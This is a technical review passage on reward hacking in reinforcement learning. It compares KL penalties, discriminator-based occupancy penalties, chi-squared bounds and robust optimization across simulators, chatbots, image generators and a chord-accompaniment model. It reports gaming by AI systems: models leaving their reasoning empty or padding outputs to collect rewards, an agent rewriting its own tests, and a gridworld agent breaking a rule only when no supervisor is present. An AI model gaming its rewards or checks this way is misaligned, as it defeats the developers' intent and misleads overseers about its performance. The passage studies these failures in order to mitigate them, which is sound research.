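The tilt formula shows that a moderate KL penalty still lets a model use its existing methods much more reliably, but penalizes a new way of reasoning far more. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and the reference is right one time in a thousand. A policy that is always right and keeps the reference's relative probabilities among correct answers has a KL divergence from the reference of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 points, less than the reward gain of almost 1. If the policy instead writes a long solution e^300 times as often as the reference would,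 the penalty on that solution is 30 points.

Without a KL penalty, any mixture of correct answers is optimal, including a single memorized solution to each problem. A penalty with weight β makes the optimum approach the reference policy's distribution over correct answers as β shrinks. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* notes that training can't target this limit directly, because the limit gives wrong answers zero probability while an ordinary language model always gives them some, so the model's KL divergence from the limit is infinite.

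Checkable rewards reduce but don't remove the need for a penalty that guards against reward errors. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a checker usually scores only the final answer, so a correct guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a valid proof. An agent with access to its own tests may rewrite them. The checker also gives the same score whether the reasoning is clear, garbled or switches between languages. A KL penalty would discourage such unusual text, so a recipe without one needs another way to keep the reasoning readable.

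*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports an exploit of this sort. A model that was supposed to describe what it observed before answering sometimes left the reasoning section empty and gave only an answer. When the researchers added a reward for length, some outputs contained extra empty sections.

### What models lose without it

The same visual-spatial work provides one of the clearer arguments for keeping the penalty. Training easily collapsed without it, but even a β of 0.0001 prevented the collapse. At that weight, a divergence of 1,000 nats would subtract only 0.1 points if the penalty applied to whole answers, so the penalty probably stabilized training without moving the optimum much. The researchers suggest that the collapse may be specific to their kind of task.

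*APO* (2025) compared GRPO with and without the KL penalty on a model that reasons about images. Without the penalty, the model scored higher on a visual mathematics test at most points in training but consistently did worse on general benchmarks. *APO* attributes the difference to forgetting, which it says eventually weakened that model's reasoning too.

*CARE-RFT* (2026) found a similar trade-off in text models. Training without a KL penalty gave larger gains on the MATH benchmark, while training with it preserved factual accuracy and calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matched how often it was right. *CARE-RFT* attributes the limited gains to the penalty having no upper bound, which lets it overwhelm the reward whenever the policy uses a token to which the reference assigns very low probability. The same property makes KL a stronger restraint than AMP's style reward. *APO*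 and *CARE-RFT* each propose a modified method, and the case for it depends on the standard penalty having drawbacks, so the benefits they report for the standard penalty are more credible.

The benefit may be specific to reinforcement learning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) added a KL penalty to the supervised training of models that researchers deliberately give a hidden bias to study. The score for retained domain knowledge changed by +0.015, +0.002 and −0.009 for three biases, all within the noise. The penalty seemed to make the bias easier to instil, but the counts are small. One bias was instilled in 3 of 12 settings with the penalty and 1 of 12 without it, and another in 3 of 6 with it and 1 of 6 without. In supervised training, the examples already limit how the model can change, so a penalty may add less.

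### Two recipes with the same β can differ

Comparisons of training with and without KL also depend on how the program applies the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested several versions on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained on MATH for 150 steps at β = 0.1. Two of the estimates, known as K1 and K3, are

K1 = log(π/π_ref)

K3 = π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π)

Both estimators average to the KL divergence over the policy's samples, but K3 is never negative. Training code can subtract the estimate from the reward, add it to the training loss, or do both.

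Adding K3 only to the loss produces a biased gradient, because it ignores how changing the policy changes the samples. This version did worse than all the versions with unbiased gradients, on MATH and on other tasks. K1 in the reward did best on MATH, and K3 in both the reward and the loss did best on the other tasks.

The bias changes what the penalty discourages. When the samples come from the current policy, the average gradient of K3 in the loss is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. That divergence mainly penalizes the policy for assigning low probability to outputs that are likely under the reference. It stays finite when the policy produces outputs that have zero probability under the reference, so it is a much weaker guard against new exploits. Some reports that a KL penalty did or didn't help may therefore be about this other penalty.

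### Moving the reference

A developer can also keep the penalty but update the reference. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to reason more briefly by discounting later rewards. Discounting can make a policy stop early and forget how to reason. To prevent sudden changes, the paper penalizes divergence from a reference that it periodically replaces with the current policy.

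This limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it goes. In the Bayesian account, each replacement turns the old posterior into the new prior and then applies the same evidence again. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, n rounds would give

π ∝ π_ref × exp(n r / β)

where π_ref is the original reference. This is what a fixed reference would give with β divided by n. In the example with A and B at β = 1, B's share rises from 23 per cent after one round to 94 per cent after five and 99.96 per cent after ten. A moving reference suits a reward that the developer trusts, because it keeps training steady without holding the model near its starting point. For a flawed reward, it only delays the exploitation.

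### Image generators

Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, show similar reward exploitation. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for training such a model on a reward, such as how well the image matches its prompt. With two earlier methods, the images became more cartoonish and over-saturated as the reward rose.

One remedy they cite, DPOK, adds a KL penalty toward the original model. The penalty is easy to calculate because each step draws from a normal distribution. If both models use the same spread σ at a step, the divergence for that step is

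|μ − μ_ref|² / (2σ²)

where μ and μ_ref are the averages that the trained model and the original aim for. Adding up the steps gives the divergence between whole sequences of steps, which is at least as large as the divergence between the finished images. The penalty can therefore charge the model for reaching an ordinary image by an unusual route.

The penalty also limits how much reward the model can gain. If the rewards of the original model's images are roughly normal, a KL limit of 2 nats allows an average gain of at most two standard deviations, by the square-root formula above. The limit applies equally to over-saturated images and to really better images that the original model rarely produces. Neupane and colleagues regularize differently, by training only a few early denoising steps at first and adding more later. At any given level of diversity, their images matched the prompts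 better than those of the methods they compared with.

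## Can a discriminator hold a policy near a reference better than a KL penalty on its actions?

A discriminator on states can hold a policy near a reference better than a KL penalty on its actions when small changes in those actions add up to large changes in the states it reaches. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, penalties on actions and on states are equivalent, so a discriminator is unnecessary. Both penalties measure how unusual the policy's behaviour is, which is a poor guide to whether that behaviour is good.

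### Unusual actions and unusual states

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows the difference with a simulated patient who has type 1 diabetes. A policy sets the insulin doses, and its training reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The policy learns to give slightly less insulin in each state than the reference policy, which imitates a standard controller. These small reductions accumulate, and the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions captures only the slight difference in doses in each state, while a penalty on the occupancy measure also captures the obvious difference in how often the patient is in each state.

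The chain rule for KL divergence shows how the two penalties are related. The probability of a whole run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's responses. The responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, leaving

KL(runs) = average over the policy's runs of Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t))

Suppose the reference controller's doses vary independently and normally around some average, and the new policy lowers each dose by a tenth of a standard deviation. The KL divergence is 0.005 nats per dose, or 5 nats over 1,000 doses. If the body added up the doses, the new policy would lower the total by about 3.2 of the total's standard deviations. The KL divergence between the two distributions of totals is also 5 nats.

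So an action penalty does register the drift if it is summed over the run, but it penalizes changes that have no lasting effect just as heavily. A policy that alternately raised and lowered doses by a tenth of a standard deviation would also have a divergence of 5 nats, although the distribution of the total would not change. A coefficient large enough to prevent the drift would therefore prevent many harmless or useful changes too. A penalty on the totals would be zero for the alternating policy and 5 nats for the drifting one.

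The action penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues analyse takes a discounted average over steps instead of a sum, so many small departures still produce a small penalty. They prove that no such penalty, with any f-divergence, can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. In their counterexample, at least half of all runs start in states that the policy can never leave. Nearly all the other runs start in a good state, from which the policy can move to a bad state and never return. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reference policy makes that move with probability 1 in 100 at each step. Doubling this probability cuts the good state's discounted share of the time in these other runs from a half to a third, yet the KL divergence is only 0.004 nats per step spent there. The proof fixes the penalty first and then chooses a horizon long enough to dilute it, so it applies mainly to averaged penalties.

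### Chatbots and agents

In single-turn chat, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. The prompts come from a dataset, so the policy can't affect which ones it gets. The density ratio of a prompt-answer pair is therefore the ratio of the probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to that answer, and the action and occupancy penalties are equal for any f-divergence. If each token counts as a separate action, the two KL divergences are still equal, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text.

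Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two KL divergences to differ for language-model agents that hold long conversations or use tools, because a tool's output can be unpredictable and different actions may lead to the same state. But this also depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the entire transcript, the probabilities of the tool's outputs cancel and the two divergences remain equal. They differ if the discriminator sees less than the transcript, such as only the files an agent leaves on a disk. Two agents can leave identical files after running different commands, and only an action penalty would count that difference.

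### A guarantee for correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues also ask when a policy trained on an imperfect proxy reward can be trusted to improve on the reference policy. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two can differ by any amount.

For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. But a policy controlling some of the cars in a traffic simulator learned to stop indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp. Motorway traffic moved faster, but the cars behind on the ramp never got through. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as training on a correlated proxy that leaves the policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

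Their main theorem states that

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) √χ²]

Each gain is the policy's average reward minus the reference policy's, in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. The last term uses the ordinary chi-squared divergence of the policy's occupancy measure from the reference's. The proof takes three steps:

1. Standardize both rewards and write the proxy as r times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − r².
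2. As the policy moves away from the reference, the remainder's average can rise. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it rises by at most the remainder's standard deviation times √χ².
3. At most √(1 − r²) √χ² of the proxy gain is therefore spurious, and the rest is r times the true gain.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the policy has a chi-squared divergence of 1. The spurious part is then at most 0.6. If the proxy gain is 0.9 standard deviations, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375.

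The same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ², so improvement is guaranteed only if the policy achieves more than √(1 − r²) of the largest proxy gain possible at its divergence. That threshold is 60 per cent for a correlation of 0.8 but 95 per cent for a correlation of 0.3, so few policies are likely to reach it with a weak proxy.

Multiplying the bound by constants turns it into a training objective:

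maximize proxy return − λ √χ², with λ = σ √(1 − r²)

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. The closer the correlation is to 1, the less regularization the policy needs. The reference policy has no proxy gain and no divergence, so the bound for it is exactly zero. A policy that maximizes the objective therefore has a bound of at least zero and can't be worse than the reference. But it may simply be the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for every r there are environments where both rewards could improve, yet the bound never rises above zero.

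Chi-squared also rules out the heavy-tailed failure from the previous section, as long as the proxy's variance is finite. The policy in that example gained 10 points of proxy reward at a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

### The discriminator as a penalty

In most environments there is no formula for the occupancy measure, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the density ratio with a discriminator. They call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). At each iteration, the program runs both the current policy and the reference policy, then trains the discriminator to tell their state-action pairs apart. The discriminator's output d estimates log t, where t is the density ratio. The policy then trains on

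proxy reward − (λ/√χ²) e^d

with χ² also estimated from the discriminator. Since e^d is an estimate of t, the penalty grows in proportion to the density ratio and has no upper limit. At a density ratio of 100, it is 100 λ/√χ². The KL version of the method subtracts λd, which is only 4.6 λ at the same ratio. AMP's bounded style reward can cost the policy at most w_S.

In practice the exponential penalty needs a cap too, because training without one ended in numerical errors. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller hardly changed the results. In one environment, the cap was 0.1 and the proxy's standard deviation was 0.08, so a penalty about as limited as AMP's seems to have been enough there.

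The discriminator's task is easier here than in AMP. In three of the environments, the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so the two policies' behaviour overlaps from the beginning. The reference policy can also generate new samples at every iteration, whereas AMP uses a fixed set of motion clips.

### Five experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested action and occupancy penalties in five environments.

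| Environment | Training reward (proxy) | True reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | average speed | short commutes | imitation of a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic | leaves out political costs | includes them | imitation of hand-written and real government strategies |
| Glucose | emphasizes the cost of insulin | patient's health risk | imitation of a standard insulin controller |
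| Chat | reward model with 70 million parameters | reward model with 8 billion | model fine-tuned on example answers |
| Tomato gridworld | tomatoes that appear watered | tomatoes actually watered | policy trained on the true reward, with 10 per cent random actions |

In the gridworld, a robot can stand in a sprinkler, from which every tomato looks watered. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with each type of penalty at a range of coefficients, with five random seeds each. The next table gives the median true reward at the best coefficient. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands. The state-action penalties use the full occupancy measure, while the state-only ones ignore actions.

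| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State-only KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | n/a | 7.07 |
| State-only chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | n/a | 9.07 |
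| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
| State-action chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | n/a | 8.54 |

The glucose results strongly support comparing states. Even the best action penalty did no better than the reference policy, while the state-action chi-squared penalty came close to a policy trained on the true reward. The state-action KL penalty did almost as well, so most of the improvement came from including states.

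The choice of divergence mattered more in the tomato gridworld, where state-action chi-squared scored 9.17 and state-action KL scored 6.86. The chi-squared policy also beat the policy trained on the true reward, so training on the true reward must have been imperfect. But the reference policy here was already close to ideal, so penalizing divergence from it added information about the true reward that the proxy lacked.

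The other results are more mixed. In the pandemic simulator, the KL penalty on states alone did best but still fell far short of training on the true reward. In traffic, the chi-squared penalty on states alone barely improved on the reference policy and did worse than either action penalty.

All these figures are for the best coefficient, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring the true reward. A developer who has only a proxy can't do this. For state-action chi-squared, the best λ was a fifth of σ in traffic, glucose and the gridworld. The theorem's formula gives that value for a correlation of 0.98, so unless the proxies were that good, the formula would have given more regularization than worked best.

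Too much regularization can also do harm. In the glucose simulator, state-action chi-squared scored about −48 at a λ of 0.01, −51 at 0.025 and −113 at 0.05. The last score is well below the reference policy's −73, although in theory a larger λ should bring the policy back to the reference. When the policy is close to the reference, the true log-ratio is near zero and the discriminator's output is mostly estimation error. A large λ probably made the policy optimize for that error.

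### What the chat result shows

The chat experiment compares two divergences but doesn't test a discriminator, because the program calculated both penalties from the models' probabilities. Chi-squared scored 16.94, with a standard deviation of 0.07 between seeds, and KL scored 16.81, with a standard deviation of 0.27. These ranges overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

Chi-squared's advantage was reliability. It improved on the reference policy at five of the nine coefficients tested, while KL did so at only two. GPT-4o-mini also compared answers from each method at its best coefficient with the reference model's answers. The chi-squared policies won 52 to 54 per cent of these comparisons. The KL policies won a median of 51.5 per cent, but one of the five won only 12 per cent, evidently because it had exploited the proxy.

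The comparison may be unfair to KL, though, because some of the difference in reliability may come from the implementation. Laidlaw and colleagues added the penalties to the training loss instead of subtracting them from the reward, and their KL formula is the K3 estimate. As the previous section explained, K3 only weakly discourages new exploits when it is used in the loss. Their chi-squared formula has the same flaw, but its gradient also includes half the gradient of the intended chi-squared divergence, which does discourage new outputs.

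### When no coefficient works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether an occupancy penalty could even in principle select the right policy. They used four gridworlds:

- In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upward, but a cell at the bottom gives an unearned 5 points each time the agent presses it.
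- In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route crosses a forbidden cell, and the training reward only penalizes this when a supervisor is present.
- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds, but a switch makes each rock worth 10 points in training, compared with 1 for a diamond.

For each gridworld, they trained a safe policy in a version without the exploit, a hacking policy on the flawed reward and a good policy on the true reward. They then calculated

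flawed return − λ × divergence from the safe policy

for all three, and checked whether any positive λ ranked the good policy above both others. The table gives the percentage of ten seeds in which such a λ existed. The training method produces values for actions, and Opryshko and colleagues turned these into policies in two ways. One favours high-value actions smoothly (softmax), and the other takes the best action but acts at random 5 per cent of the time.

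| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

When the hacking policy has the highest flawed return, the inequalities behind the test imply that a suitable λ exists only if the good policy gains more flawed reward per unit of divergence than the hacking policy does. Suppose the good policy gains 10 points over the safe one at a divergence of 2, and the hacking policy gains 40 at a divergence of 4. The good policy ranks above the safe one only if λ is below 5, and above the hacking one only if λ is above 15, so no λ works. If the hacking policy had a divergence of 12 instead, any λ between 3 and 5 would work.

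The penalty treats good and bad new behavior alike because it depends only on how often each policy does something, not on the result. A better way of collecting diamonds and a trip to the switch are both new to the safe policy. Whether either is worthwhile despite the penalty depends on how much reward the flawed reward function gives for it, and it gives ten times as much for a rock as for a diamond. In Absent Supervisor, the exploit only shortens the route, so the hacking policy probably had less to gain.

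A difference in reference policies can explain the apparent conflict with the tomato result of Laidlaw and colleagues. Their reference policy was nearly ideal, so the good policy was close to it, whereas in the test by Opryshko and colleagues the good policy had to differ more from the reference. The test doesn't contradict the theorem either, because the theorem guarantees only a policy no worse than the reference, not the best one. The test ranks just three finished policies, and training with the penalty might find a fourth that improves safely on the reference. The percentages also depend heavily on how the policies choose their actions.

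Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that filters the experiences a policy learns from. Before training on a new experience, it predicts the policies that would result from training with and without it, and scores both using the reward and value estimates learned so far. It discards the experience if including it would lower the score. The method doesn't rely on closeness to a safe policy, and the policies it produced performed about as well as ones trained on the true reward.

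That method needs initial data free of reward hacking to train its reward model. In five of the seven tasks tested, training on a frozen reward model built from such data worked as well as training on the true reward, so the clean data probably provided much of the benefit. If the reward model already rewards the wrong thing, the filter won't catch policies that exploit it.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

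Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the occupancy measure but derive a stricter objective. The true reward could be any function whose correlation with the proxy is r under the reference policy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions, which is a max-min problem. With g as the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst-case true gain is

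r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²)

Subtracting g² makes this bound less pessimistic than the earlier one. Part of the policy's shift away from the reference produced the proxy gain. The unknown part of the true reward is uncorrelated with the proxy, so only the rest of the shift can lower it. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.375 to 0.46.

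The new formula and the old bound are both positive exactly when g exceeds √(1 − r²) √χ², so the new formula doesn't certify any additional policies as improvements. It can still lead training to a different policy because it ranks policies differently.

Liu and colleagues report that their policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's and competitive true rewards. Their method maximizes the worst-case return, so that comparison favours it. They chose r for each environment by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case return. This is possible in practice, unlike choosing λ by the true reward, but they acknowledge that it is hard to know which worst case is meaningful when r is unknown.

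Another version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic. It shows which features the worst-case reward would weight most heavily, so designers can see where the proxy is vulnerable. In tests, it lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features absent from training.

### How accurate the discriminator must be

The bounds assume exact density ratios. If the policy does something the reference never does, the true ratio is infinite and the penalty should rule that behaviour out. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's policies still visited such state-action pairs. They attribute this to training the discriminator for only a few updates per iteration, which made it underestimate the ratios. This problem differs from the lag described in an earlier section, because too little training can leave the ratios wrong even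 if the policy doesn't change.

To test this, they trained ORPO again with the same objective but many more discriminator updates. The policies spent much less time in state-action pairs the reference never visited, and their worst-case returns improved. Overtraining the discriminator is less of a problem here than in AMP, because the policy can still learn from the proxy reward, and fresh samples from the reference make it harder for the discriminator to memorize particular ones.

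More data reduces the error in the estimated ratio only slowly. Liu and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, apart from a constant, so halving it could take 16 times as many samples. The average is taken over the reference's behaviour, so large errors on behaviour the reference hardly ever shows barely affect it, even though a policy is most likely to find an exploit there.

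Liu and colleagues found no policy that left the reference's range in the pandemic and glucose simulators. However, they used the discriminator's own output to detect such departures, and they caution that it may have missed rare events.

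## Do discriminator rewards restrain sequence models where a KL penalty does not?

In one study of musical accompaniment, a discriminator reward restored variety that a policy had lost despite a KL penalty. But that penalty was very weak and pulled the policy toward an unusual reference model, so the study doesn't show that a discriminator can do something a KL penalty can't. Two studies of language models also report gains from adversarially trained classifiers. Those classifiers learned to recognize good answers rather than natural ones, which makes them closer to reward models than to style rewards.

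### Chords for a live melody

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a small transformer to play chords along with a live melody. Their method, generative adversarial post-training (GAPT), adds a discriminator reward to reinforcement learning, and they compare the discriminator's role to the KL constraint's.

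At every sixteenth note, the policy chooses a chord token. It knows the melody and the chords so far, but not the note about to sound. It first learned by copying the chords of existing songs. Songs contain few mistakes to recover from, so a model that has only copied them adapts poorly in live playing. The policy therefore went through 1,000 updates of reinforcement learning, with three rewards in equal parts:

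- The coherence reward comes from learned models that judge whether the chords fit the melody. One kind compares numerical summaries of the two, and another estimates the probability that they belong together.
- The rule reward subtracts points for invalid sequences, too much silence, stopping early, and repeating one chord more than four times in a row.
- The discriminator reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the estimated probability that a chord sequence comes from a real song. The discriminator sees the chords but not the melody.

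The objective also includes a small entropy bonus and a KL penalty with β = 0.001.

Without the discriminator, the policy exploits the coherence reward by repeating a few simple chords that score well. The rule against repetition doesn't prevent this, because the policy can alternate between two chords. A musician who tried an earlier system without a discriminator complained, "It just keeps giving me the same two chords."

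Wu and colleagues measured harmony as the share of melody frames in which the current chord contains the melody's pitch. They measured diversity with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct patterns a set of chord sequences contains. They tested on held-out songs from the training collections and on a collection the chord policy never trained on.

| System | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unseen collection | Diversity, unseen collection |
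|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

On the test songs, the discriminator closed about four fifths of the gap in diversity between the policy and real songs. But more diversity isn't always better. The output of the model that only copied was more varied than the real songs, but its chords often didn't fit the melody.

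The gain in diversity looks reliable. Over three training seeds, diversity averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.1. The discriminator also raised diversity under a variant of GRPO, from 16.9 to 26.6. But the diversity score relies on the chord encoder of a coherence reward model that the policy had trained against, so a score from an independent encoder would be more convincing.

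The gain in harmony is less certain, because it was only 0.02 and the standard deviation between seeds was 0.017 with the discriminator. The policy's chords also became slightly richer, averaging 3.18 different pitches instead of 3.00. A randomly chosen pitch would fall inside the richer chords about 1.5 percentage points more often, which could account for much of the gain. Wu and colleagues consider the difference in richness too small to suggest that any model exploited the measure.

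The gap was wider with a simulated partner, a second model that improvised the melody and reacted to the chords. The policy trained without the discriminator scored 0.540 for harmony and 5.7 for diversity, compared with 0.648 and 12.9 for the full method. The model that only copied scored slightly higher than the full method on harmony (0.650) and much higher on diversity (18.1), presumably because the partner adapted to it and it rarely had to recover from anything.

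Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems: the copying model, GAPT, and a reproduction of the earlier system ReaLchords. GAPT had the highest average rating on all three questions. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and the musician's sense of control. In these sessions, GAPT's diversity was 11.8, against 9.8 for ReaLchords, while harmony was nearly equal. But ReaLchords was trained on one song collection instead of three, and without the entropy bonus. The musicians didn't try GAPT with only the discriminator removed, so GAPT's higher ratings can't be attributed to the discriminator alone.

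### Where the discriminator fell short

Doubling the discriminator's weight cut harmony from 0.497 to 0.456, lower than with no discriminator, and didn't improve diversity (26.3). The discriminator doesn't receive the melody as input, so a policy trained with too much weight on its reward can play natural chord sequences that don't fit the melody. Doubling the coherence weight instead made almost no difference, with harmony at 0.494 and diversity at 26.7. The discriminator therefore still preserved diversity at half its relative weight, but its reward competed with harmony when its weight was too large.

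When Wu and colleagues removed the rule penalties, the policy began to produce invalid sequences that broke the pattern of their notation, in which a chord starts with an onset token and continues with hold tokens. Every real song in the data follows this pattern, so an up-to-date discriminator should detect a violation immediately. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output brought harmony back to 0.488 and diversity to 25.1.

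Two weaknesses described in earlier sections could explain this failure. The reward −log(1 − D) can't fall below zero, so a policy that abandons natural chords loses only about 0.69 against an optimal discriminator, which a larger gain in coherence would outweigh. Alternatively, the discriminator may have been out of date and scored the invalid sequences too highly. The two explanations could be distinguished by the discriminator's scores for those sequences, which would be near zero in the first case and high in the second.

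The discriminator trained for only 67 update steps over the whole run, each made up of eight gradient steps. During the first 200 policy updates, it trained once every five updates. After that, it trained only when its reward had averaged more than 1 over the last three policy updates, which is the gating mentioned in an earlier section. Only 27 of its update steps fell in the last 800 policy updates.

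A threshold of 1 is high. With an optimal discriminator, −log(1 − D) can average at most log 2, or 0.69, and the policy reaches that only by matching the data exactly. By the time the average passes 1, the discriminator must already be inaccurate on the current policy. An exploit that averaged 0.9 would never trigger an update, even though it would earn a higher reward than perfect imitation. This makes the good results somewhat surprising. Since the language-model student described earlier did exploit a fully frozen discriminator, a few well-timed updates may be enough to prevent the worst exploitation.

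The discriminator became less useful when it was given the melody as well as the chords, with diversity falling to 23.5 and harmony to 0.467. Wu and colleagues suspect that it memorized particular pairs of melody and chords. There may also be a more basic problem, because a songwriter knows the whole melody when choosing the chords, whereas the policy must choose each chord before it receives the next note. A discriminator that receives both melody and chords can recognize the policy by its late reactions, which the policy can't avoid.

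### Did the KL penalty get a fair test?

Wu and colleagues conclude that the KL constraint is insufficient in their setting because the policy collapsed onto a few chords even though its objective included the penalty. But at β = 0.001, the penalty is only 0.1 points for a chord sequence to which the policy gives e^100 times the reference's probability. The published tables include no other value of β, so they show only that a discriminator improves on a weak KL penalty.

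Wu and colleagues also use an unusual reference, a separate model that receives the whole melody, including notes the policy hasn't received yet. They report that earlier work on this task failed to train a good model with the initial policy as the reference. A penalty toward the separate model should encourage the policy to anticipate the melody, but it may also encourage safe chords.

Suppose the next note will call for an F chord or a G chord equally often, and the policy can't tell which. The reference can. It gives the chord that fits a probability of 0.80, the other one 0.01, and a C chord, which is acceptable either way, 0.19. The policy with the lowest average KL divergence gives each chord a probability proportional to the geometric mean of the reference's two values:

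- F: √(0.80 × 0.01) = 0.089
- G: √(0.01 × 0.80) = 0.089
- C: √(0.19 × 0.19) = 0.19

After scaling, the policy plays C 52 per cent of the time and F and G 24 per cent each. The reference plays C only 19 per cent of the time. A larger β could therefore make the accompaniment more repetitive. If so, KL would be insufficient here because of this choice of reference, not because of a problem with KL penalties in general.

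A discriminator that sees only chords may still have an advantage for this task. Suppose the initial policy plays progressions A and B equally often, whatever the melody, and real songs also contain them equally often. One trained policy learns to play A for the first of two melodies and B for the second, because they fit. Another plays A for both. Each has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the initial policy, so the KL penalty is the same for learning to follow the melody as for getting stuck on one progression. The discriminator penalizes only the second policy, since the first still plays A and B equally often overall. As with the insulin doses in the previous section, the comparison allows a useful change because it leaves out certain details, in this case which melody each progression accompanies.

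Image generators could show a similar difference, because a discriminator that saw only finished images would ignore the denoising steps that the KL penalty counts. If its reference images were photographs, it should also penalize the over-saturated, cartoonish look that reward training can produce, even if the original model sometimes produced it. These predictions are based on what each method compares and don't account for how easily an image model could fool a trained discriminator.

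A fair comparison for the chord task would need several things:

- A range of β for both references, the initial policy and the model that sees the whole melody, and a range of discriminator weights, including weights below 1.
- Versions with only the discriminator and only the KL penalty, each with several seeds.
- A plot of harmony against diversity for every run. The KL penalty would lose only if no value of β matched the discriminator's best combinations of the two.
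- A diversity measure that plays no part in the reward.
- Ratings from musicians who play with the best version of each.

### Rewards for reasoning

A discriminator can also provide a reward where no other exists. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used only worked solutions to train language models to reason. A second network, the critic, estimates the probability D that a piece of reasoning is good, and the policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D). They use a KL penalty throughout, so their experiments don't compare it with the discriminator reward. The experiments do show what happens when a discriminator learns style in a task where style isn't the goal.

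A model with 3 billion parameters solved 31 per cent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems when the critic was trained with the usual labels, which mark every expert solution as positive and every policy solution as negative. When Fanconi and colleagues instead labelled a policy's solution as positive if its final answer matched the expert's, accuracy rose to 56 per cent, and the correlation between the reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. The correlation reached 0.54 when they also corrupted expert solutions, for example by changing a number, and labelled these as negative so that the critic could no longer rely on the expert's writing style.

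With the changed labels, the critic no longer separates the policy from the experts, because a correct answer in any style counts as positive. Its output therefore no longer estimates the density ratio between policy and reference, and the reward no longer keeps the policy near the experts' way of reasoning. The reward works more like a learned answer checker, with the expert's final answer as the correct one.

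The learned reward does fairly well as a checker. Fanconi and colleagues tested three models on three sets of questions, and the best version of the learned reward beat supervised training on the same solutions in seven of the nine combinations, although choosing the best of three versions each time favours their method. On the mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 85.8 per cent with the learned reward and 70.1 with supervised training. The model scored 89.0 with a reward that only checked the final answer, and that reward beat the learned one in all nine combinations.

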